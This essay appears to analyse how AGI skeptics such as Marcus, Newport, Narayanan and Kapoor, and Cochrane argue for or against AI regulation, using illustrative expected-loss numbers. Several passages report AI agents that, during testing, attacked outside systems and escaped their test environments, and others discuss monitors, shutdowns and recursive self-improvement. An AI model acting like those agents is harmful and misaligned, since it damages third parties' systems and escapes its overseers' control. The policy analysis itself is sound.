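Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, has long doubted that AGI is near. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) argued that OpenAI's GPT-5, which had already been released, fell short of the claims made for it. Yet he has wanted a government agency for AI since at least May 2023, when he testified before the US Senate. In his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, which Hendrix (2024) discusses with him in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, he complains that AI companies expect the public to bear the costs of misinformation and of kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel".

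Marcus (2026) gave his fullest recent explanation that September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*. Current machines worry him because they are unreliable and people are rapidly giving them power over the world, and he does not think they are too smart. He sums up his view as "my p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high". He doubts that AI could wipe out humanity, since people live all over the globe and would fight back. But he takes catastrophe seriously, and mentions AI-generated pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure.

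Marcus blames the design of large language models, which are often brilliantly right but sometimes wrong in ways nobody can predict. He prefers deterministic AI, and points out that no search engine or route planner has ever hacked a website on its own. But determinism isn't quite the property he needs, because a deterministic program can still be consistently wrong, and a route planner couldn't hack a website even if it behaved at random.

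The mathematical results of 2026 weaken Marcus's doubts about AGI more than they weaken his case for regulation. A proof checker rejects a bad proof before anyone relies on it, but an AI agent on the internet can do harm before anyone checks its work.

Some opponents of regulation accept that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, and conclude that lawsuits are enough. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, replies that commercial aviation has both liability and regulation, and needs both. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley had said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies meant to watch them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and that nobody knew how existing law applied to issues like copyright or mass-produced misinformation. These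 are good reasons to want more than lawsuits, but they don't answer Hawley's point about industries controlling their regulators. Marcus reports that Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

Other critics of the AI companies see less need for new law. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when the government could use the laws it has. They suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a slowdown because they are spending money so quickly. If existing law covers most present harms, enforcing it would bring much of the benefit without new rules, so b in the formula above would be smaller.

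Marcus has since asked for more than light oversight. On September 29, the day AI companies signed the White House accord, he called self-regulation "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In October, after news of a fairly serious incident involving Anthropic's agents, he demanded a temporary recall, like one for cars with defective brakes, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026). He compared the government's request for more disclosure to asking criminals for monthly reports on their crimes. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left the industry and said its internal controls were nowhere near what people expect of a nuclear power plant.

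### Why Marcus opposed the Sanders-Casar bill

Marcus supported regulation but did not support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. According to a post that Marcus (2026) quotes in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause all AI development in the United States, ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and punish violators with 20 years in prison.

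Marcus welcomed the attempt to draft a bill and said that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary. He objected that the bill's ban would cover all research into superhuman AI and would be permanent unless Congress passed another act to lift it. He thought the United States was sure to fall behind because it would be acting alone. He also complained that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers, such as AI that plans to disempower humanity, and neglected current ones.

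His remaining objection was that the bill's drafters were naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, which would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". These abilities are indeed hard to measure. AI has already solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so a prosecutor might argue that existing systems exceed human cognitive performance, while a defense lawyer could list ordinary tasks at which they fail.

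Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. Aguirre's proposal would let companies keep developing narrow AI tools, along with systems well below the current frontier in programming, cyber ability and autonomy. They could develop systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "a capable independent authority", with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment, control and oversight. Marcus liked this version because it set a high bar that companies had a reason to try to meet.

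Aguirre's wording is a conditional rule that is strict until a developer satisfies the authority, whereas most such rules are lenient until a trigger is met. Marcus says the leading companies have no serious plan for the risks, so presumably none of them could satisfy the authority today, and the rule would begin as a pause. In the running example, it belongs with strict limits. The authority would also have to define "sufficient", so the measurement problem remains, although an agency can usually revise a test faster than Congress can amend a statute.

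### Newport on the pursuit of superintelligence

When he criticized the bill, Marcus said that more proposals would follow in an article with Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. Newport is even more dismissive of AGI than Marcus. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He considers the idea that AI will program ever better versions of itself a story futurists have repeated since the 1960s.

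This is the weakest part of his argument. One reader replied that leading models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, in early 2026 and had completely solved it by September. In November, METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress. That makes self-improvement hard to dismiss as only a story, though it does not show that superintelligence is coming.

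Newport bases his case for intervention on events that have already happened, mainly the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of the summer of 2026. Brangham and Norris report in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in that attack, and that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents with their own agents. Newport says OpenAI took a kind of agent that millions of programmers use every day with few problems, added dangerous features, removed restrictions, and ran many copies in a poorly secured environment. He says it wanted to make fast progress on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He compares this to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. If the companies continue this way, he expects "more cyber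 mayhem than catastrophic risk".

Newport thinks the companies take such risks because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, agrees that the industry's alarmed insiders are sincere, but adds that their sincerity gives nobody else a reason to believe them. Newport concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public. The reader who mentioned ARC-AGI-3 also pointed out that models from Meta and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped their test environments, so the beliefs of two companies can't be the whole explanation.

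The right remedy depends on the explanation. Public scrutiny may embarrass the companies into behaving better if strange beliefs are the problem. But if the problem is competition, a company with ordinary beliefs would run the same experiments, and only rules that bind every company would help.

Newport wants scrutiny first. Newport (2026), in *It’s Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, asks Congress to find out three things:

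- which specific kinds of system are causing the problems, and why the companies run such experiments
- why internal safety procedures didn't stop the attacks after the first one, and whether anyone should face criminal liability
- how far apocalyptic beliefs influence what the companies research and how fast

An AGI skeptic has little reason to oppose such an investigation. Hearings cost little, and the answers would be useful whether or not AGI is near. If Newport is wrong about superintelligence, the recklessness he describes is more dangerous than he thinks, and investigating it is more valuable.

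### Whether talk of AGI diverts attention

Some supporters of regulation think AGI should not frame the debate. In 2023, journalists began describing a "schism" between people who worry about AI safety and people who work on AI ethics. The linguist Emily Bender rejected this as ahistorical in a post that OODA Loop republished. She contrasted fears inspired by fantasies of all-powerful AI with efforts to address the harm people are already doing in the name of AI. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, gives examples of such harm, including racist policing, software that marks down résumés with feminine wording, and traumatic, low-paid work by contractors in Kenya for OpenAI.

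The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further and attack the ideas behind the race to build AGI. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they discuss a group of ideologies, including longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Newport's third question to Congress is on a similar subject.

AlgorithmWatch, a European organization that investigates automated systems, makes the diversion objection in detail in a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp. They argue that once people assume AGI is coming, they treat it as a constraint on policy, when it should be one of the outcomes that policy can promote or avoid. They also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, whose profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. A company can also present itself as responsible by funding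 safety research, without answering for harm it is causing now.

AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously. It wants assessments of how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights, and research into particular harms such as election misinformation. Loi and colleagues describe how those harms could lead to catastrophe, with human rights violations eroding democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against threats to their existence.

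Salvaggio argues that talk of AGI mainly hides corporate power. He complains that people discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid asking how AI companies might do so. He would rather they study the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design advanced faster than its safety and whose failings changed how companies build cars.

The running example can also account for diversion. Suppose lawmakers have time for only one AI bill, and light oversight prevents 2 units of present harm but displaces a law that would have prevented 3. Its losses rise to 2 and 701, so it no longer dominates the option of no new rules. The break-even probability is 2/301, or about 0.66%. A skeptic who puts the probability of AGI soon at 1% should still support light oversight, but one who puts it at 0.5% should not.

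How much diversion happens is harder to establish. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellow it funded worked for one of the four senators who later led the Senate's work on AI. These facts show that people worried about AGI have money and access, but not what would have happened without them. New York's RAISE Act is better evidence, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents with mass casualties or enormous property damage. That excludes a biased hiring program, no matter how many people the program rejects.

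But since the summer of 2026, the same measures have appealed to both sides. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do* (2026) calls for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluation before deployment, and enforceable limits on what agents are authorized to do. The hacking could lead someone who has never thought about AGI to want all of these, as a person who fears AGI would.

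### Measures that present harms do not justify

Other measures make sense mainly to someone who takes AGI seriously. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that in November 2026 California announced proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of her FRONTIER Act, which would recognize recursive self-improvement as a source of catastrophic risk. Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on such self-improvement, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally.

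| Measure | Benefit if AGI never comes |
|---|---|
| Incident reports, independent tests, whistleblower protection | Clear, because agents have already attacked outside systems |
| Limits on what agents may do | Clear, for the same reason |
| Independent monitors in AI companies | Some, because the attacks began in the companies' own tests |
| Emergency shutdown | Some, if today's agents got out of control on a larger scale |
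| Rules on recursive self-improvement | Little |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Little, and a high cost |

Skeptics can still support the measures in the last two rows, but their case for doing so depends on how likely they think AGI is to come soon. Suppose a speed limit on self-improvement would do only 0.1 units of harm, because it rarely binds if human researchers remain indispensable, and would reduce the loss by 50 units if AGI came soon. The limit would be worth having if the probability of AGI coming soon were above about 0.2%. Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, might put the probability lower than that.

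### What Marcus's pause requires

A general pause causes too large a loss for the dominance argument to support it. In the running example, strict limits lead to a loss of 350 units if AGI does not come soon, so they would have to prevent more than 350 units of present harm to be better than no new rules in both futures. That is 175 times the benefit assumed for light oversight.

Marcus therefore needs his further premise that unreliable AI could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds AGI. His argument then depends on the probability of that catastrophe rather than the probability of AGI. Suppose that taking agents off the internet would do 35 units of harm, and would prevent 350 units if such a catastrophe were otherwise coming. The recall would be worthwhile only if the chance of that catastrophe were above 10%. Marcus, whose "p(dystopia)" is high, would presumably say it is. Someone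 who expects mayhem rather than catastrophe, as Newport does, could accept all of Marcus's complaints about current AI and still reject the recall. If Newport is also right that agents cause few problems in ordinary use, a recall would take a useful tool from millions of programmers because of experiments they had no part in.

Marcus also has to assume that a pause would end. He wants it to last until AI is reliable and trustworthy, but he says the industry doesn't really have a way to make language models reliable and engineers may have to go "back to square one". If nobody finds a better method, his temporary pause would come close to the permanent ban he opposed, at least for language models.

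One of his objections to the Sanders-Casar bill was that the United States could not pause for long on its own without falling behind. He proposes a deal with China. He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks whether anyone is sure that China would build the technology that American companies say they must build first.

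## Skeptics who prefer resilience to restriction

Some AGI skeptics take catastrophe seriously but oppose many of the restrictions that people worried about AGI want most. The best known are Narayanan and Kapoor. They count as AGI skeptics here because they don't expect AGI soon, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they ask readers not to call them AI skeptics, because they expect AI to change the world as profoundly as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), their earlier essay, argues for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. It argues against nonproliferation, policy that limits how many people or firms can obtain powerful AI.

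### Making policy when experts won't agree

Some experts think AI may become a superintelligence that escapes human control. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think it will remain a tool that people can control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this disagreement to last because the two camps also interpret evidence differently. More research is therefore unlikely to produce a consensus, and governments have to act without one.

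Narayanan and Kapoor think the compromise that politicians would naturally seek will fail, because some measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Containing a superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people who use AI to commit terrorism, undermine democracy or exploit others, and they think the best protection is to spread power and make AI widely available. Transparency helps against both dangers, so it needs no compromise.

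This step relies on a claim about how policies work rather than on a formal decision rule. It gives another reason to doubt that a measure halfway between light oversight and strict limits would bring half the protection. But a government can compromise in other ways, such as leaving most AI models open to everyone and holding back only those that give expert help with biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against splitting the difference doesn't rule this out.

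These skeptics also reject expected value as a decision rule, partly because they distrust estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They add that nobody can be sure whether some policies help or harm, since restrictions might make a catastrophe more likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor then apply the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They contrast a licensing requirement for AI developers with public funding for defenses against AI. The same fear might motivate both, but only the licensing requirement stops people from doing something they want to do. In 2024, companies protecting their interests opposed a proposed AI safety law in California, but so did scholars. Narayanan and Kapoor say many of these scholars objected mainly because the state seemed to be exceeding its authority, based on premises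 the scholars did not share.

In decision-theoretic terms, this principle is a constraint. It removes some options before anyone compares losses, so it could rule out a license even if the license had the lowest expected loss. The options it removes depend on what reasonable people can reject, which changes with the evidence. In April 2025, someone could reasonably doubt that AI agents would attack strangers' computers without being asked. That has been much harder to doubt since the summer of 2026, so a rule on how companies test their agents no longer needs a controversial premise, although a permanent ban on superintelligence still does.

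Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies to be robust, meaning "helpful, or at least not harmful", if their main assumptions prove wrong. This standard resembles robust satisficing but, taken literally, is stricter because a policy must do at least as well as inaction in every future. This nearly requires the policy to dominate inaction, so light oversight passes only if it prevents enough harm from existing AI to outweigh its burdens.

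Finally, they want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Researchers know very little about how criminals actually use AI, and the public AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover. Governments could fund better research, require companies to report how people use their systems and what goes wrong, and tell researchers what evidence would be useful. This is option-value reasoning, but regulators would have to spend money to learn more, whereas the government in the forest example only had to wait.

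### Four groups of measures

The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens distinguish four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly, because its risks are hard to identify before people use it. Resilience also involves acting early, but its aim is to limit the damage from whatever happens. If thieves steal a powerful model, for example, a resilient society will already have fixed much of the software they could use it to attack.

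Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals into four groups:

1. **Strengthening society:** protecting democracy, the free press and equitable labor markets.
2. **Building the capacity to respond:** funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, requiring transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, and improving international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
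3. **Guarding against particular harms:** early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and incentives for defenders, such as software companies, to use AI.
4. **Spreading AI and its oversight:** promoting competition, partly through open models, whose weights anyone can download. This group also includes making AI widely available for defense and having several regulators instead of one.

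They call the measures in the first three groups "no regret" policies because the measures are helpful whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that spreading AI could make a superintelligence harder to control. For now, they recommend spreading it cautiously and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

A measure can help in every future and still not be worth its cost. Suppose a program to secure hospital computers costs 5 units and prevents 4 units of harm if AGI does not come soon and 30 if it does. The program is worth buying only if the probability of AGI soon is above 1/26, or about 4%. To be a no-regret policy, it would have to prevent at least 5 units of harm even if AGI does not come soon. Whistleblower protection probably meets that standard because it costs so little. Making labor markets equitable is a far larger project, and people who agree about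 AI may disagree about whether it is worth the cost.

### The case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation measures include export controls on computer chips, licenses to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce these measures for long. Many organizations have published the code, data and methods needed to build capable models, and a government can afford even the most expensive training. Criminals can ignore a licensing law. As better methods and cheaper hardware reduce the cost of training, inspectors would have to watch more and more computers, and enforcement would become more intrusive.

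They also think a society that relies on nonproliferation suffers more when nonproliferation fails. In the 2000s, malicious programs called worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. If most software depends on a few AI models, a flaw in one of them could likewise expose many users. A leak would be especially dangerous if governments had neglected other defenses because they trusted the restrictions. Concentration also gives fewer researchers the access they need to study the models' safety.

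Narayanan and Kapoor favor putting the main defenses where attacks arrive. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, and nothing in the request shows which one is asking. But a spam filter can block the fraudster's message, and an employer can train staff to recognize it. Against biological weapons, they want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders and governments to track dangerous materials. These precautions also work against attackers who don't use AI.

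Their best evidence comes from computer security. In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that people stopped worms by paying outsiders to report flaws, testing software automatically and improving how they distributed repairs, rather than by restricting computers. Some automated testing tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful. Teenagers brought down major websites, and earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

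The comparison is less reassuring for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. DNA screening also has gaps if some suppliers don't take part. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique posted online, calls biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk, because AI could contribute to one just by reducing the skill an attacker needs, without acting on its own.

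### Thompson's objection and the marks of an extraordinary measure

Kapoor and Narayanan were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls their 2025 essay one of the best pieces he has read about AI and accepts much of what it says about the economy. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. But he writes that cars, which changed the world, "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses," and he asks what happens if AI learns to build better AI.

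According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson argues that AI is an abnormal technology because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee. He concludes that governments must adopt extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he never specifies the rules.

It also concedes that the slow spread of AI through the economy does not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how much society invests in defense.

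They identify three marks of an extraordinary measure:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, when the harm has not yet occurred. This counts for more if a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

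A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. This softens the 2025 argument about freedom, which ruled out restrictions that reasonable people reject. A duty to report incidents, passed by a legislature, has few or none of the marks, while an emergency order banning open models would have all three.

Export controls on chips are harder to classify. They guard against expected harm and burden chip makers, who have not misused anything. The 2025 essay lists them as an example of nonproliferation, but the 2026 essay calls them a modest intervention because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods. So whether a measure looks extraordinary also depends on how familiar it is.

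Kapoor and Narayanan use history to show how burdensome extraordinary measures can become. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The limits have been partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI. Chips come closest, but people abroad can use powerful models over the internet or download open ones that are only months behind the best. Earlier, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

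A delay of a few months still has some value. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Thompson could agree that the time is wasted if nobody uses it to repair hospital computers. The remaining dispute is about restrictions meant to last, which Kapoor and Narayanan think governments would have to keep tightening.

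They have a plausible explanation for why governments neglect resilience. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the US federal government finds difficult. A president can restrict a few companies without any of that, and the burden falls on the companies creating the risk.

### Other objections

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay, questions the idea that spreading AI helps governments cope with surprises. Its example is a government that wants to tighten sanctions on terrorists quickly, which would find a few large banks much easier to direct than thousands of cryptocurrencies. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the failure of one large bank does more damage. Both points can be true, but the analogy is a problem for their promise to change course, because changing course would require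 a government that can direct AI developers.

The AI Futures Project also denies that safety advocates want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It says most proposed rules have protected open projects, and it expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones. If so, restricting the largest companies would reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the concentration of power. This weakens the claim that measures against superintelligence must concentrate AI in a few hands. But if open models are only months behind, an exemption for them cannot last long after company models become dangerous.

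The reply to the principle about freedom is that Narayanan and Kapoor apply it inconsistently. They want governments to prevent AI from entrenching bias, and people disagree about that too. The objection has some force, because a principle that forbids every law based on a disputed belief would forbid much of what they support. They need to explain why a disputed belief about discrimination can justify a restriction when one about superintelligence can't.

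The reply raises a similar objection to their distinction between speculative risks and risks like nuclear war. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and a quarter put it above 40%, but nobody concludes that governments should ignore the risk.

Events have also tested a claim central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) observe that the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 took place during research and testing, before the public had access to the models. Rules on how customers use AI would not have prevented them. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a company deploys an agent as soon as it connects the agent to the internet, but then they should want rules that cover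 what companies do inside their laboratories.

None of these critics rejects resilience as a whole. The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor perhaps "75% allies" and supports many of the same measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says their conclusions about resilience and decentralization can hold without it. Its own argument is that AI is so abnormal that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

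### What both sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three *AI 2027* coauthors in the magazine Asterisk, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong AGI, roughly, as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, equally well but faster and more cheaply. The three coauthors' median forecasts for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon, but they agreed that if someone built and deployed it within a decade, their view of AI would have failed.

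Both sides nevertheless supported the following:

- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during training as well as at the end.
- The law should better protect whistleblowers and independent researchers.
- Governments should hire people who understand AI.
- No current AI system should have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decision-making.
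- Governments should watch for rapid improvement in AI that a company keeps secret.

The two sides disagree about almost everything that would normally decide the matter, so their agreement is better evidence for a no-regret policy than either side's support alone. Most items on the list resemble light oversight. Both sides also thought spreading AI through the economy was generally good, but they did not jointly endorse open models.

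In the statement, both sides predicted that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The Navier–Stokes solution came less than a year after the statement, so both sides underestimated the pace of progress, at least in mathematics.

### A skeptic's case for a limit on self-improvement

In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended his view of AI as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His main example of a possible discontinuity was recursive self-improvement, but he said he was not losing sleep over it.

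In September, Narayanan went further in a Substack note about a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its own research AI had taken over. He expects that companies will hand AI every task they can specify clearly, that people will still do the hard-to-specify work between those tasks, and that this will slow research down. He considers that a good thing, because people can check what is happening at each point where they are needed. Fully closed-loop research would remove these points, so he calls it "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than thresholds based on computing power, superintelligence or harm.

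Narayanan's concern about self-improving AI is that people would lose the ability to oversee AI research. He quotes OpenAI's statement that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do so safely. He is not predicting an intelligence explosion, and he argues in the same note that even successful self-improvement would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. For example, a better-designed model cannot make a clinical trial finish sooner.

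A skeptic can therefore support a measure aimed specifically at AGI without expecting AGI. The rule will rarely constrain anyone if Narayanan is right that people will remain necessary, but it will apply if he is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement, so the rule also protects against their own possible error.

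The proposal departs from the 2025 essay, which preferred regulating the use of AI to regulating its development. By the standards of the 2026 essay, it is only mildly extraordinary because, although it is precautionary, it restricts the companies that would create the danger, and a legislature could pass it in the normal way.

Calling this "tractable" may be optimistic. A regulator can estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model, but would need inspectors inside the company to judge whether people still oversee its research. Piper (2026) reports in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to reduce the human role in their research over the next two years, until people mostly read experimental results and review reports. A company might claim that someone who approves such reports is overseeing the research, even if that person no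 longer understands it, so the law would have to define oversight.

### Could policy change course in time?

Spreading AI, unlike the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's program, fails their own test of robustness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that promoting open models brings 20 units of benefit if AGI does not come soon and adds 100 units of harm if it does. The break-even probability of AGI soon is 20/120, or about 17%. Someone who puts that probability at 1% should expect a gain of 18.8 units and support open models. At 20%, the expected result is a loss of 4 units.

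This is a reasonable bet for a skeptic who accepts expected value. It is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to justify, because their recommendation makes sense only if the dangerous future is unlikely enough, and they reject policies based on such probabilities. They could reply that banning open models is not robust either, since a ban does harm if AI is normal technology. That is true, so robustness cannot settle the question. Their principle about freedom is a reason to let people publish models, but not a reason for governments to promote publication.

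The bet becomes safer if governments can halt open releases early enough to avoid the extra harm. If there is a 50% chance that they would, the break-even probability rises to 20/70, or about 29%. Governments cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, but they can try to prevent the next release. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so a government that first sees the danger in a company's most advanced model would have about that long to act. In the same essay, they complain that the US government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, which both sides of the debate support.

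Governments would also need a sign that it was time to act. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that people may not know AGI exists even after someone has built it. They plan to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early-warning system that would report when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Closed-loop research might be a clearer sign, if outsiders can see it. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

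A conditional rule would help with the delay. Congress could decide now that certain open releases must stop if inspectors find that a company has closed the loop, rather than start debating the question during an emergency. Lawmakers could also favor ways of spreading AI that are easier to reverse. A company that gives hospitals and software makers access through its own servers can withdraw that access later. But this leaves control with the few large companies whose power Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce.

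## Skeptics who oppose safety regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor want fewer restrictions than most people who fear AGI, but they still want AI companies to disclose what they are doing. Other critics oppose new safety rules more broadly. In the running example, a skeptic who puts the chance of AGI soon at 1% gains only about 2 units from light oversight. Opponents can therefore argue that oversight is more burdensome or prevents less harm than the table shows, that it won't stay limited, or that the wrong people will end up controlling it, without having to show that it would be a disaster.

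### How far the numbers can move

At 1%, having no new rules leads to an expected loss of 10. If light oversight costs c units, its expected loss is c + 6.99, so it is worthwhile as long as c is below about 3. If the cost stays at 1, light oversight must reduce the loss when AGI comes soon by at least 99 units, compared with the 300 in the table. Both limits change with the probability:

| Chance of AGI soon | Highest worthwhile cost | Smallest worthwhile reduction in the AGI loss |
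|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 999 |
| 1% | 3 | 99 |
| 5% | 15 | 19 |
| 20% | 60 | 4 |

The objections matter most to people near 1%. Someone at 0.1% already rejects light oversight, and someone at 20% would support it even if it cost 50 times as much as the table assumes.

Two objections to light oversight can succeed together even if neither would alone. At a 1% probability of AGI, light oversight is still worthwhile if it imposes a loss of 2 units, or if it reduces the AGI loss by only 150. If both are true, its expected loss is about 10.5, which is higher than with no new rules.

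A skeptic who puts the probability at 1% can reject strict limits without any of these objections. The cost of strict limits would have to fall from 350 to about 7 for them to do better than light oversight.

### Cochrane and the "We Must Act Now" letter

On July 13, 2026, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham published an open letter about AI's effect on the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release *We Must Act Now* (2026) reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Two days later the letter had nearly 2,000, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

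ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes the four-sentence letter at length. The signatories think AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could then transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They think this could bring large-scale job losses as well as major gains in living standards. They want leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI toward complementing people.

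John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, criticized the letter the following week on the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*. He hopes AI will be one of the defining technologies of the age, as the steam engine was in the 1830s. He doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, but notes that even the biggest inventions have never made the American economy grow by 10% or 15% a year.

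Cochrane's main complaint is that the letter's signatories admit they don't understand what AI will do, yet want to start steering it. Under economists' standard test, supporters of a proposed regulation should identify a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and consider how the rule itself might fail. Cochrane says nobody behind the letter has identified the market failure.

He also thinks job losses are the wrong thing to fear. When machines took over weaving in Britain, skilled weavers lost wages, but cloth became so much cheaper that output grew and the industry employed far more people. He expects AI to take over some of the tasks in a job and leave workers more time for the rest. He says governments can respond to mass unemployment if it appears. He compares this to aviation, where nobody told Orville Wright where to put the flaps and people made flying safe by fixing problems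 as they found them.

Korinek answers in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's release that steam and electricity gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". An AGI skeptic can reasonably reject this argument, because it assumes the rapid progress that the skeptic doubts. Cochrane's advice to wait is therefore sensible for a skeptic on jobs, because layoffs show up in official statistics and a government can pay unemployment benefits after they begin.

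His advice works less well for safety. A company that runs a reckless experiment doesn't pay for all the damage it does to others, which would count as a market failure under his test. The attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026 are an example. People could learn from airplane crashes because crashes are hard to hide, but an accident inside an AI company may stay secret unless someone has a duty to report it. The history of flying is therefore a better argument for incident reporting than against it.

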